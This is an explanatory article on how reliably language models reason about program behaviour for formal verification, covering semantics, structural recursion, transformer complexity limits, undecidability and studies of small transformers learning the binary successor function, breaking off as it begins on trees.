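# Language models' reasoning about program behaviour and its reliability in formal verification

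## What program behaviour, recursion and verification mean

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does. Someone specifies what the program must do in a language with exact rules, then proves, usually with the help of software, that the code does it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have only recently been applied to this work. Developers ask them what code will print, whether a function will ever stop, or whether an implementation matches its description. The models' answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong, so trust in an answer has to rest on something other than how it reads. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this is older than the models and comes from the theory of programming languages.

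### State, trace and semantics

Take a program of three lines:

```
x = 2
y = x + 3
x = x * y
```

A *program state* is the values of all the program's variables at one moment during execution. After the last line, x holds 10 and y holds 5. The *execution trace* is the whole sequence of steps and states the program passes through. A program that reads input has a trace for each input, but this one reads none, so it has a single trace.

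The *semantics* of a programming language are the rules that fix what each of its constructs does. Software Foundations' *Imp*, a textbook chapter that builds a miniature language from scratch, has a rule for assignment that runs roughly as follows: if an expression evaluates to n in the current state, then assigning it to x leads to the same state with x changed to n. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, work with finer rules, each of which makes one atomic move. Under such rules the second line of the program takes three moves:

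```
⟨y = x + 3, σ⟩ → ⟨y = 2 + 3, σ⟩ → ⟨y = 5, σ⟩ → ⟨ε, σ[y ↦ 5]⟩
```

Here σ stands for the state, ε for "nothing left to execute", and σ[y ↦ 5] for σ with y set to 5. One rule looks up x, another adds, and a third stores the result.

The meaning of a symbol lies entirely in these rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues illustrate this with a "+" that subtracts, so that 2+2 gives 0. The same redefinition sends the three-line program somewhere else:

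| Line just executed | State if "+" adds | State if "+" subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | x = 2 | x = 2 |
| y = x + 3 | x = 2, y = 5 | x = 2, y = −1 |
| x = x * y | x = 10, y = 5 | x = −2, y = −1 |

A short program can produce a long trace if it contains a loop. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a programming contest, a loop of a few lines that reads a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running total. On the string 00110, the loop runs five times, and the total takes the values 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9. On a string of 1,002 alternating digits, it runs 1,002 times and the program prints 251502. *Output prediction* is the task of stating such a result without running the program. A tester can also ask for the program's state partway through, such as the total just before iteration 502, which is 63,250.

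### Structural recursion

A recursive function calls itself, and nothing in that idea prevents it from doing so for ever. *Structural recursion* is the safe kind, in which a function calls itself only on smaller parts of its input and so must terminate. The standard small example is addition on unary numbers, which are tally marks in formal dress. In the version that Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, use, there are two constructors, that is, two ways to build a number. `I` is the number one, and `S n` is the successor of n, the number that comes after it. Two is therefore `S I`, and three is `S (S I)`. Addition needs one case for each constructor:

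```
add I m     = S m
add (S p) m = S (add p m)
```

One plus m is the successor of m. To add the successor of p to m, add p to m and take the successor of the result. The sum 2 + 1 then reduces like this:

```
add (S I) I
  → S (add I I)     S I has the form S p, with p = I
  → S (S I)         the first number is now I
```

No call to `add` remains, so `S (S I)`, or three, is the answer. (Each arrow bundles three smaller moves: replace the name `add` by its definition, put in the arguments, pick the case that fits.)

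Each self-call removes one `S` from the first number. A unary number contains finitely many `S`s, so the first number eventually becomes `I`, and the case for `I` makes no further call. This argument covers every pair of numbers and doesn't require running the program.

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions and proofs. It checks each proof mechanically and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules. In some proof assistants, termination matters for logical reasons, because a proof is itself a program and one that never ends could pass for a proof of anything. Software Foundations gives a one-line example, a function that is declared to return a proof of the proposition `False` but only calls itself. If the proof assistant accepted this function, `False` would be a theorem, and every other statement would follow from it.

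The Rocq Prover, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, therefore applies a *guard condition* to each recursive definition. One argument must be declared as decreasing, and in that position every self-call must receive something that the text of the definition shows to be a piece of the original argument, typically a variable obtained by taking that argument apart. Addition passes because its self-call receives p, which comes from taking apart `S p`. The manual also gives an example that fails, `wrongplus`, which declares the first number as decreasing but takes the second apart. Rocq rejects it with an error saying that the call has "principal argument equal to "n" instead of a subterm of "n"". `wrongplus` would still always stop, because its second number shrinks, and Rocq accepts the same body if the second number is declared as decreasing instead.

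Correcting the label does not make every such function acceptable. The manual of Lean, another widely used proof assistant, gives a function that returns a list counting down from n. Lean accepts it when the definition matches n against the pattern n′ + 1 and calls itself on n′. Lean rejects a version that computes the same list by testing whether n equals zero and otherwise subtracting one. That version terminates because of facts about subtraction, which the rules for structural recursion, "fundamentally syntactic in nature", do not use. The Coq tutorial *Well-founded Recursion using Equations* gives a similar example, a function that removes duplicates from a list by keeping the first element, filtering its copies out of the rest, and calling itself on what is left. Filtering never lengthens a list, but the guard condition cannot detect this. Merge sort fails the same check, as the textbook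 chapter *Library Cpdt.GeneralRec* shows.

*Well-founded recursion* gets around this. The programmer names a quantity that cannot decrease for ever and proves that each recursive call lowers it. For the duplicate remover, the length of the list works. Choosing the quantity takes care. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of x and y returns x if y is zero, and otherwise calls itself on y and the remainder of x divided by y. The second number shrinks with each call, because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor, and the tutorial's formal definition relies on this. The tutorial's prose instead gives the sum of the two numbers as the quantity that shrinks, but the sum does not always shrink. From 3 and 5, for example, the algorithm moves to 5 and 3, and the sum is 8 both times.

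### What one can ask about a program

A loop for factorials, adapted from Software Foundations, serves for all the kinds of question that people put to models:

```
z = x
y = 1
while z != 0:
    y = y * z
    z = z - 1
```

Someone may ask what a program outputs for one input. If x is 4, y ends as 24, and anyone can check this by running the code.

A question may also concern all inputs, such as whether the loop stops for every x. It does if variables hold only natural numbers, as in the textbook's language, but not if they can be negative, because from −1 the variable z goes to −2, −3 and so on without reaching zero. Running the code will not settle this, because a run that has not ended yet may still end. Equivalence, which means that two programs give the same result on every input, also concerns all inputs. The Rocq manual has one addition function that recurses on its first number and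 another that recurses on its second. They agree on every input, but showing this requires a proof by induction, because no finite list of matching sums covers every case.

The most demanding question is whether code meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program is required to do. In words, the Software Foundations specification for a program that adds 2 to a variable X is that if the program starts in any state where X is n, and it ends, then X is n + 2. Someone has to write the specification before anyone can prove that the program meets it. A program that loops forever meets this one trivially, because it only covers runs that end, so termination needs a separate proof.

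Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next. Chen and colleagues' benchmark tests only whether a model can work out a program's outputs and states on given inputs. They describe this skill as one component of verification work and add that correctness still requires a specification and independent verification.

### Testing, proof and certificates

Edsger Dijkstra, in his ACM Turing Lecture (1972), called testing a very effective way to show the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception that Dijkstra allowed elsewhere. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. This takes four tests for a function of two true-or-false values, but more than 10³⁸ for a function of two 64-bit integers, which is impractical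 for most purposes.

A proof covers the untested inputs too. For the factorial loop on natural numbers, it requires a loop invariant and a ranking function, both of which Dijkstra wanted programmers to supply with every loop they wrote. A *loop invariant* is a condition that holds before the loop starts and after each iteration. Here y × z! = x! works. It holds at the start, when y is 1 and z equals x. Each iteration moves one factor from z! into y, which leaves the product unchanged. When the loop ends, z is 0, and since 0! is 1, y equals x!. A *ranking function* is a quantity that decreases at every iteration and cannot decrease for ever, such as z in this loop.

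Invariants and ranking functions are short, and checking them is far easier than finding them. Both are *certificates*, which are evidence for a claim in a form that a separate program can check. A *witness* is a certificate for one particular behaviour. For example, when the factorial loop is started at −1, the fact that z is negative at the start and stays negative is a witness of non-termination. It is a finite description of an infinite execution. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects certificates by fixed rules.

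A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim and *complete* if it accepts every true one. The guard condition is meant to be sound but is not complete, as the duplicate remover shows. Because termination is undecidable, any automatic check that is sound for programs in general must reject some that terminate. Soundness matters more for verification, because a false rejection may take a programmer an afternoon to work around, whereas a false acceptance in a proof assistant can make every theorem in it worthless.

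Lean separates finding a reason that a recursive function terminates from checking that reason. Its elaborator does the search, trying each argument in turn and then looking for some other quantity that decreases. It writes the reason in a form that the kernel, Lean's proof checker, can check. The elaborator can use any heuristic because the kernel checks the result. When a language model only states that a function terminates, it provides no such evidence to check.

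### How a transformer answers, and what a shortcut is

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. The software first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed stack of *layers*. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets every position draw on information from earlier positions, in proportions that depend on the text, and a further calculation then updates each position separately. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a transformer does not call itself. It has to imitate any recursion within its layers or spread it over the tokens it writes. It can do the latter when it produces a *chain of thought*, intermediate text before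 the final answer, which for a question about code may amount to a written-out trace. This can improve accuracy a great deal. One model that Chen and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 74.8% of its completed answers right with reasoning set high and 25.2% with reasoning at its minimum.

Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs fit a large body of examples, but the network can fit them well without learning the rule that produced them. Similarly, someone who learns about leap years from the calendars of a lifetime may conclude that every fourth year is one, which is correct for 1901 to 2099. The actual rule leaves out years divisible by 100 unless they are also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year and 2100 will not be. "Every fourth year" is a *shortcut*, a learned procedure that gives right answers on most of the training data without following the rule that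 defines the task. The year 2100 is an *edge case*, a valid input of a kind so rare in the data that average accuracy hardly reflects it. Over a full 400-year cycle, the shortcut is wrong three times, so it is 99.25% accurate. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers that they trained on recursive functions, such as adding one to a binary number. The networks learned shortcuts and failed on edge cases that were rare in the training data.

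## What theory says transformers can compute

A transformer that answers without writing a chain of thought passes the question through its layers once, so a model with 32 layers can do at most 32 layers of computation in sequence. A longer question does not raise this limit, because each layer processes all positions in parallel. The model therefore cannot use a separate layer for each iteration of a loop that runs 1,002 times. It can still reach the right answer if there is another method that needs few enough sequential steps, and for many loops and recursive functions theorists can say whether such a method probably exists.

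### Circuits of constant depth

Theorists usually study this question with *Boolean circuits*, which are networks of gates, without cycles, that turn input bits into output bits. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. A *threshold gate* counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits of threshold gates whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows, and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially in n (for example, as n² or n³).

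Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers fall inside TC0 if they store each number with about log n bits, where n is the input length. That is enough bits to point to any position in the input. Roughly, the proof works because attention takes weighted averages, and threshold gates can do the sums and divisions in a constant number of levels, so a constant number of layers also needs only a constant number of levels. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that the bound still holds if the number of bits grows polynomially with the input length. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, point out that if the number of bits is fixed, transformers are limited to AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates and cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number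 of ones.

TC0 contains more problems than "constant depth" suggests. Chiang lists division among them, along with adding or multiplying whole lists of numbers. A TC0 circuit can compute the product of a thousand numbers without stepping through the loop a program would use, so a high iteration count doesn't prove that a question is hard.

Deep nesting is a better candidate for something transformers cannot handle. Take the formula (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1), where ∧ means "and", ∨ "or" and ¬ "not". The natural way to evaluate it is with a recursive function that calls itself on each half and combines the results, which here gives 1. A transformer can check that the brackets of such a formula match, as Chiang notes. Evaluating such formulas is *complete* for a class called NC1, meaning that every problem in NC1 reduces to it. NC1 circuits have gates with two inputs and a depth that grows like log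 n. They can do everything TC0 circuits can, and most complexity theorists believe they can do more. If so, no transformer that answers at once can evaluate every nested formula. Under similar conjectures, such transformers also cannot solve directed graph connectivity, the problem of determining whether a chain of arrows leads from one node to another. Finding out whether one function in a program can end up calling another, through any chain of calls, is an example of this problem.

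Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, so these impossibility results are conditional. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their bound concerns exact solutions and large n, so a transformer might still solve all the short cases, or most of the long ones. The bound also covers only pure transformers. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), models that mix attention with recurrent layers, which carry a state forward from token to token, can express tasks that neither can alone.

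### Skipping the steps of a finite-state machine

A *finite-state machine* has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the next input symbol. A loop is a finite-state machine if it reads one symbol per iteration and its variables can take only finitely many values. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* how many layers a transformer needs to compute every state such a machine passes through on T symbols. T layers are enough, one for each step, but real networks have far fewer layers than tokens.

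Parity is the simplest example:

```
odd = False
for b in bits:
    if b == 1:
        odd = not odd
```

Someone who runs this loop updates one value over and over. A transformer can do it in a single layer:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State, updated step by step | odd | even | even | odd | odd | even |
| Average of the bits so far | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 4/6 |
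| Ones so far (average × position) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Attention that weighs all earlier positions equally computes the averages for every position at once. The average and the position number together determine the count. The second part of the layer, which treats each position separately, then maps the count to "odd" or "even". A counter modulo 3 works the same way with three remainders. The last step is the weak point of Liu and colleagues' construction, because the network has no general method for taking remainders and must store the answer for each count up to some maximum.

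Counting works for parity because the order of the bits makes no difference. For machines where order matters, Liu and colleagues use a more general method that represents each input symbol as a function from states to states. In the parity machine, 1 is the function that swaps "odd" and "even", and 0 is the function that changes nothing. Composing the functions of neighbouring symbols gives the effect of two steps, composing those results gives the effect of four, and after ten rounds the network has the effect of 1,024 steps without needing to compute the state halfway through. This works for every finite-state machine, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

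Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a standard transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can accept or reject a string of length n as a given machine would. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for about 64 symbols and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, each of which would take one more layer.) The construction shows only that this depth is sufficient, so other networks of the same depth may handle longer strings.

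Transformers can simulate many machines with less than logarithmic depth. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in the 1960s that every finite-state machine can be broken into simple components. A large class, the *solvable* machines, needs only two kinds: counters that wrap round, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. A transformer can imitate each of these in one layer, so the depth of Liu and colleagues' network depends on the number of states but not on T.

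### Five variables that change places

Now take a program in which every line shuffles the same five variables:

```
a, b, c, d, e = b, a, c, d, e
a, b, c, d, e = a, c, d, e, b
a, b, c, d, e = e, b, c, a, d
```

Liu and colleagues show that, unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer of constant depth and polynomial width can track the values of five variables through swap sequences of every length, because the automaton that tracks them is not solvable. With three or four variables the automaton is solvable, and a constant-depth network can simulate it.

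The difference goes back to a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986. Let σ and τ be two shuffles that give different results when applied in different orders. Suppose a program applies σ if condition x holds, then τ if y holds, then undoes σ if x holds, then undoes τ if y holds. If only one condition holds, its shuffle is undone and every variable returns to its place. If both hold, some variables end up moved, so the final arrangement shows whether "x and y" is true. With five variables, σ and τ can be chosen so that the resulting shuffles serve as the σ and τ of a longer program, and so on to any depth, so these programs can encode nested formulas like the one above. With four variables or fewer, the resulting shuffles do nothing by the third level at the latest. Any method that could track five variables through every such program in constant depth could therefore also evaluate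 every nested formula in constant depth.

This matters for code because ordinary programs contain the same structure. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, note that the five-object problem can be expressed as evaluating code or as tracking the pieces in a chess game. A model that could immediately answer any question about a program's output would have to solve that problem.

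Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) tested the prediction about depth on a close relative of this task that uses the 60 even permutations of five objects. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences and measured how far into a sequence the best network of each size stayed at least 95% accurate. According to their fitted line for depth, 6 layers reach about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 313, so doubling the length requires roughly five more layers. Doubling the width added only about seven permutations. Both fits are close (r² of 0.93 for depth and 0.98 for width), but the networks had the correct running result as a label at every position during training.

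### What a network can represent and what training finds

So far the positive results say that suitable weights exist. Training may or may not find them, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 symbols with the correct state labelled at each position. For every machine, including the one that shuffles five objects, the best of 20 runs got above 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. This doesn't conflict with the bound, because the length was fixed at 100. Many individual runs were unstable. The parity networks also got worse when the share of ones moved away from the 50% seen in training, and when the strings grew longer. Their errors were concentrated on counts of ones that had been rare in training, as one would expect if the network counts the ones and then looks up the remainder.

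Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a "shortcut", even if it is exact on every input. The parity networks learned a solution of this kind that worked only for common counts, so it is also a shortcut in the same sense as the leap-year rule, and rare counts are the edge cases where it fails.

Altabaa and colleagues got a worse result on parity, where their four-layer networks failed to fit even the training data. This is probably because their networks learned only from the answer for the whole string, whereas Liu and colleagues' networks also learned from the answers for its first bit, its first two bits and so on. There is a partial theory of why a single answer is hard to learn from. Flipping any one bit of the input flips the parity, and only a very narrow range of weights can compute a function this sensitive, so the small adjustments made in training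 easily miss it.

In the 19 tasks that Altabaa and colleagues tested, the bounds predicted failure much better than success. Two of the tasks, both about finding paths in graphs, probably lie outside TC0, and the small transformers failed at both. The transformers learned 8 of the 17 tasks inside TC0. Their failures included following two or three lookups in a row, where each result determines the next lookup. The researchers also tested five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. At the largest input size, these models solved only 2 of the 15 TC0 tasks they attempted. Membership in TC0 alone therefore gives little reason to trust a model's immediate answer to a problem.

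Results on code are consistent with this. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote the shuffling task as code with occasional print statements that reveal the state. Transformers failed at it, while some recurrent networks succeeded.

### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought allows more dependent steps because each token the model writes becomes input for the next position. A result that took 32 layers to compute is then available to the first layer at that position. With t written tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps grows to about t times the number of layers.

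*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how to construct transformers that simulate t steps of any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on tapes, by writing t tokens. Each token records one step, and attention finds what the machine last wrote in the cell it is now reading. A Turing machine can in turn simulate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n, in time of about t² + n² up to logarithmic factors, so a chain of thought gives transformers no power beyond that of ordinary computation.

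| Written steps on an input of length n | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | still only problems in TC0 |
| about n | at least every finite-state machine, including five-variable shuffles |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

The second row gives a later, tighter result, which Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper restates with a proof sketch. In principle, then, a few words of reasoning about a long loop add almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. For the shuffled variables, writing out the state about once per line is enough, because each new state then depends only on the previous one and the next line of code.

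The tokens also have to carry intermediate results. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) finds that models given a polynomial number of blank filler tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0.

Simulating a Turing machine takes one token per step, and a line of Python can require many of those steps, since large numbers have many digits and looking up a variable may mean moving along a tape. The larger difficulty is that a short program can have an enormous trace. Adding a single digit to a loop's bound multiplies the number of iterations by ten, so the trace can grow exponentially with the length of the program text. Unless the loop has a shortcut, a polynomial number of written steps will not be enough.

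No fixed polynomial budget of chain-of-thought steps is enough for all polynomial-time problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, for any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n steps and any ε above zero, transformers can solve some problems in r(n)^(1+ε) steps that they cannot solve in r(n). For instance, there is a problem that transformers can solve in n^2.1 steps but not in about n².

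These results, too, describe what a transformer could do with suitable weights. The constructions use an idealised form of attention and slightly modified layers, and they never miscopy a value. A trained model writing out a trace of 1,000 states could make a mistake at any of them, and because each state builds on earlier ones, a mistake can carry forward.

### What no procedure can decide

Other limits hold for every method, however many steps it takes. The *halting problem* asks whether a given program stops on a given input. Alan Turing's work of 1936 led to the result that no procedure answers this correctly for every program and input. For the proof, suppose that someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns the right answer, and use it to build another program:

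```
def d(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

Given the text of a program p, `d` calls `halts(p, p)` to check whether p would stop on its own text. It loops forever if the result is True and stops if the result is False. When `d` is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if `halts(d, d)` returns True and stops if it returns False. Either result is wrong, so a `halts` that is always correct cannot exist.

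*Rice's theorem*, from Henry Gordon Rice's dissertation of 1951, extends this to nearly everything that one might ask about behaviour. It says that no procedure can decide, for all programs, any property of what they compute, unless every program has the property or none does. Take the property "returns 0 on every input", and let g be a program that has it. To find out whether some program p stops on input x, write:

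```
def q(y):
    p(x)
    return g(y)
```

Suppose a program g has some property that depends only on what a program computes, and a program that never returns anything lacks it. Let q be a program that runs p on x and then does what g does. If p stops on x, q does the same as g and has the property. If p does not stop, q never returns anything and lacks it. A procedure that decided the property would therefore also solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other properties, with g chosen to lack the property if a program that never returns anything has it. Meeting a given specification and being equivalent to a given program are normally such properties.

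If its random choices are fixed, a language model with a cap on the length of its answers is a program that always stops. For some programs, it must therefore give a wrong answer, or no answer, about whether they terminate. Better training can change which programs these are but cannot eliminate all such failures. Removing the cap doesn't help, because the model may then never stop writing.

The theorems apply only to procedures that must be right about *every* program. A model may still be right about nearly all the programs that people actually write, though only measurement can show how often. A tool can also avoid false answers by abstaining. Another way around the theorems is to restrict the language, for instance to structural recursion. Halting is also decidable in principle for programs with fixed memory, because a program that returns to an earlier state without reading new input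 will repeat forever. This is little use in practice, because even two 64-bit variables have too many possible states to check.

A model can also write certificates for a checker to verify, but some kinds of behaviour are harder to certify than others. If a program halts on a given input, its execution trace is a certificate that a checker can replay. Some endless runs, such as the factorial loop started at −1, also have short certificates. But no sound checker can accept a certificate for every endless run. If one did, a computer could solve the halting problem by running the program while trying every possible certificate in order of length, since one of the two searches would eventually succeed. Termination on all inputs is no easier to certify, and every sound checker misses some programs that do terminate on all inputs. For a particular program, though, a model may well find a ranking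 function and a proof that it decreases, which a checker can verify mechanically in finite time.

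## Small transformers trained on recursive functions

Researchers study which procedure a network learns by training networks small enough to analyse in detail on data they know completely. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* with two structurally recursive tasks, adding one to a binary number and listing the contents of a tree. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues added experiments, including attempts to fix the failures they had found.

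### The binary successor function

Three constructors build the binary numbers in these experiments. `O1` is the number one, `X0 b` is b with a 0 written after it, and `X1 b` is b with a 1 written after it. The constructors list the digits from last to first, so eleven, which is 1011 on paper, becomes `X1 X1 X0 O1`. The successor function s adds one and has a case for each constructor:

```
s O1     = X0 O1
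s (X0 b) = X1 b
s (X1 b) = X0 (s b)
```

The successor of one is two. If the last digit is 0, it becomes 1 and nothing else changes. If the last digit is 1, it becomes 0 and the function calls itself on the remaining digits, which is what schoolchildren learn as carrying. For eleven:

```
s (X1 X1 X0 O1)
  → X0 (s (X1 X0 O1))     last digit 1: write 0 and carry
  → X0 X0 (s (X0 O1))     the same again
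  → X0 X0 X1 O1           0 becomes 1, the rest stays
```

Read from right to left, the result is 1100, or twelve.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a person could infer all three cases from the successors of the numbers one to six. The function also has a practical use in verification, where a tool that moves functions and proofs from unary to binary numbers has to find something that behaves like this function.

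### How the networks were built and tested

The networks were encoder-decoder transformers. In this design, one stack of layers, the encoder, processes the whole input at once, and a second stack, the decoder, writes the output token by token. The decoder's attention covers both its own earlier output and the encoder's results. Each stack had two layers, and each layer had two attention *heads*, which are separate attention mechanisms that run side by side. Zhang and colleagues chose the encoder-decoder design because encoder-only networks and decoder-only networks, the kind most chatbots use, did worse on strings longer than those in training.

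The training data paired each number, from 1 up to at most 131,072, with its successor. The data included no intermediate steps, so the networks had to learn the function from inputs and outputs alone. Half of these numbers end in 0 and need no recursive call, a quarter need exactly one call, and only about one in a thousand needs ten or more.

The researchers trained separate networks on two digit orders. The *natural* order is the one used on paper, and the *reverse* order starts with the last digit, as the recursive definition does. They added a random amount of padding to the inputs, which the networks had to reproduce, so that longer test numbers would occupy only positions used in training. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

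By this measure the networks did almost perfectly on most numbers, which left open whether they had learned the recursive definition or a shortcut.

### Reconstructing what the networks learned

The first clues came from attention maps, which show how much weight a head puts on each token while the network writes the next one. Zhang and colleagues found what they call a *recursion head* in the last decoder layer. In natural-order networks, it focused on the digit just before the output turns into a run of 0s and stayed there until the end. In reverse-order networks, it focused on the 1s already in the output, the first of which marks the border between digits that change and digits that stay the same.

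A map like this shows only a correlation, so the researchers intervened on the decoder during generation. They first corrupted digits in the partial output of natural-order networks, which still completed the rest correctly. Changing the position codes, the numbers that encode each token's position, had a much larger effect. When the researchers moved the code for the place just before the carry to a random location, the network immediately began to output a 1 followed by 0s. When they moved the code for the last place instead, it stopped at once. The natural-order decoder therefore relied on positions computed from the input and depended little on the digits it had already produced.

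Reverse-order networks depended on the digits already in their output. The researchers replaced 0s in the carrying part of the output with 1s to test whether the networks would behave as if the carry had ended. They did so in about 93.15% of cases, copying the remaining digits without error. In the other cases, they wrote some 1s and then made mistakes.

From these tests Zhang and colleagues reconstructed a procedure for each order:

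| Order | Learned procedure | Applied to eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Copy the digits before the last 0, write a 1, then write 0s up to a stopping position worked out from the input | 1011: copy 1, write 1, write 00, giving 1100 |
| Reverse | Write 0s up to a position worked out from the input, then a 1; once the output contains a 1, copy the remaining digits | 1101: write 00, write 1, copy 1, giving 0011 |

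Both procedures edit a string by finding one place in it. Neither calls itself on a shorter number.

The learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments in training, also mattered. In natural-order networks, the recursion head appeared at a high learning rate but not at a low one. Networks trained at the low rate followed the reconstructed procedure less reliably on long strings. Their test accuracy also dropped more steeply when the training data contained only numbers with few carries, although their training accuracy stayed near perfect. Reverse-order networks still performed well under this restriction at either rate.

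The researchers also searched for signs of recursion with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read specific information from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted whether the input needed a recursive call. It was right on 51% to 66% of test cases, depending on the network, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Another predicted how many calls the input needed and was right on only 13% to 14%. A third predicted the current recursion depth at each token of the decoder, and reached 53% to 54% accuracy in natural-order networks but only 32% to 37% in reverse-order ones.

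Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a recursive algorithm or depth tracking, apart from some information in the natural-order decoder. The probes support this less strongly than the perturbation tests do. The first two probes averaged over all encoder positions, which mixes the last digit with the others, and a network may hold information in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

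### Numbers without a zero

The natural-order procedure relies on two regularities. There is normally a 0 that turns into a 1, and the output normally has as many digits as the input. Both fail for numbers that consist only of 1s. Fifteen is 1111, and its successor is 10000:

```
input                1 1 1 1
correct output       1 0 0 0 0
shortcut's output    1 0 0 0
```

For 1111, every digit carries in the recursive definition until the function reaches its first case, `s O1 = X0 O1`. The learned procedure has no equivalent of this case. It needs the position just before the carry, which here lies in the padding in front of the number. The network starts with `O1`, writes 0s and stops one token too soon, which would give 1000 (eight) instead of 10000 (sixteen).

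Fifteen was in the training data, so it only illustrates the pattern. On the test numbers of this form, natural-order networks failed 100% of the time. In 91% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the answer was one 0 short, as the reconstruction predicts. There is only one number of this form at each length, so these percentages come from few distinct inputs. Even so, the reconstructed mechanism explained both where the networks failed and what the wrong answers looked like.

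The failures are hard to find by random testing. Only one of the 65,536 seventeen-digit binary numbers consists entirely of 1s, so a network that fails only on that number is 99.998% accurate at that length. At 41 digits, it is one in about 1.1 trillion. These inputs still matter in real programs, because adding one to a value of all 1s makes a counter with a fixed number of digits overflow.

### Changing the mix of training data

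The training set, which covers numbers up to 131,072, contains 17 numbers made up only of 1s. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to give more weight to these numbers and to a second class of edge cases, in which the carry stops at a 0 right after the first digit. This second class, which includes the worked example 1011, has 16 members in the training set.

*Oversampling* puts extra copies of the edge cases into the training data. In both digit orders, it improved accuracy on edge cases considerably and hardly changed accuracy on other numbers. *Gradient up-weighting* leaves the data unchanged but multiplies the adjustment each edge case makes to the network. This made the networks worse on ordinary numbers. This may be because most training batches contain no edge cases, so the network gets occasional large adjustments instead of the many small ones that oversampling would give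 it.

Zhang and colleagues describe oversampling as only a partial solution. They argue that nobody could have identified the edge cases beforehand, because doing so requires knowing the algorithm the network has learned. This claim is slightly too strong for this function. A tester with the recursive definition could try to cover each of its three cases at the end of a long carry, and would find the numbers made only of 1s that way. But nothing in the definition would point the tester to the second class, and a function without a known definition would have no cases to cover.

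Researchers who train networks on arithmetic now often plan for rare carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of multiplication, skewed its training data so that every number of carries from zero to seven was well represented. Its three main networks still got only 89%, 80% and 78% of products exactly right. Multiplication is harder than adding one, but the result shows that balanced data does not guarantee that a network learns an exact procedure.

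Networks trained on uniformly random numbers can handle rare carries fairly well. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tested small transformers that had learned to add two, three or four numbers below 1,000. The researchers selected networks with more than 97% accuracy on ordinary sums and gave them sums in which every column carries as much as possible, such as 999 + 999. The networks remained generally accurate but did worse with more numbers to add, especially on these sums and on sums close to a change in the number of digits.

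Carries also affect how much data a network needs. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) compares transformers that learn to compute 3n + 1 or 5n + 1 with numbers written in different bases. For 5n + 1, bases 10 and 20 needed the fewest training examples. In base 10, five times a digit ends in 0 or 5, and the incoming carry is at most 4, so one carry can never set off another. Bases 6 and 12 are easy for 3n + 1 for the same reason. In an experiment with decoder-only networks and four bases, the amount of data needed correlated at 0.95 with a measure of how far carries travel and at −0.32 with input length.

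### Listing the contents of a tree

Adding one involves at most one recursive call at a time. A binary tree requires two, because each branch holds a value and two smaller trees. Here is a tree with a at the top, c on the left and t on the right:

```
Branch 'a' (Branch 'c' Leaf Leaf) (Branch 't' Leaf Leaf)
```

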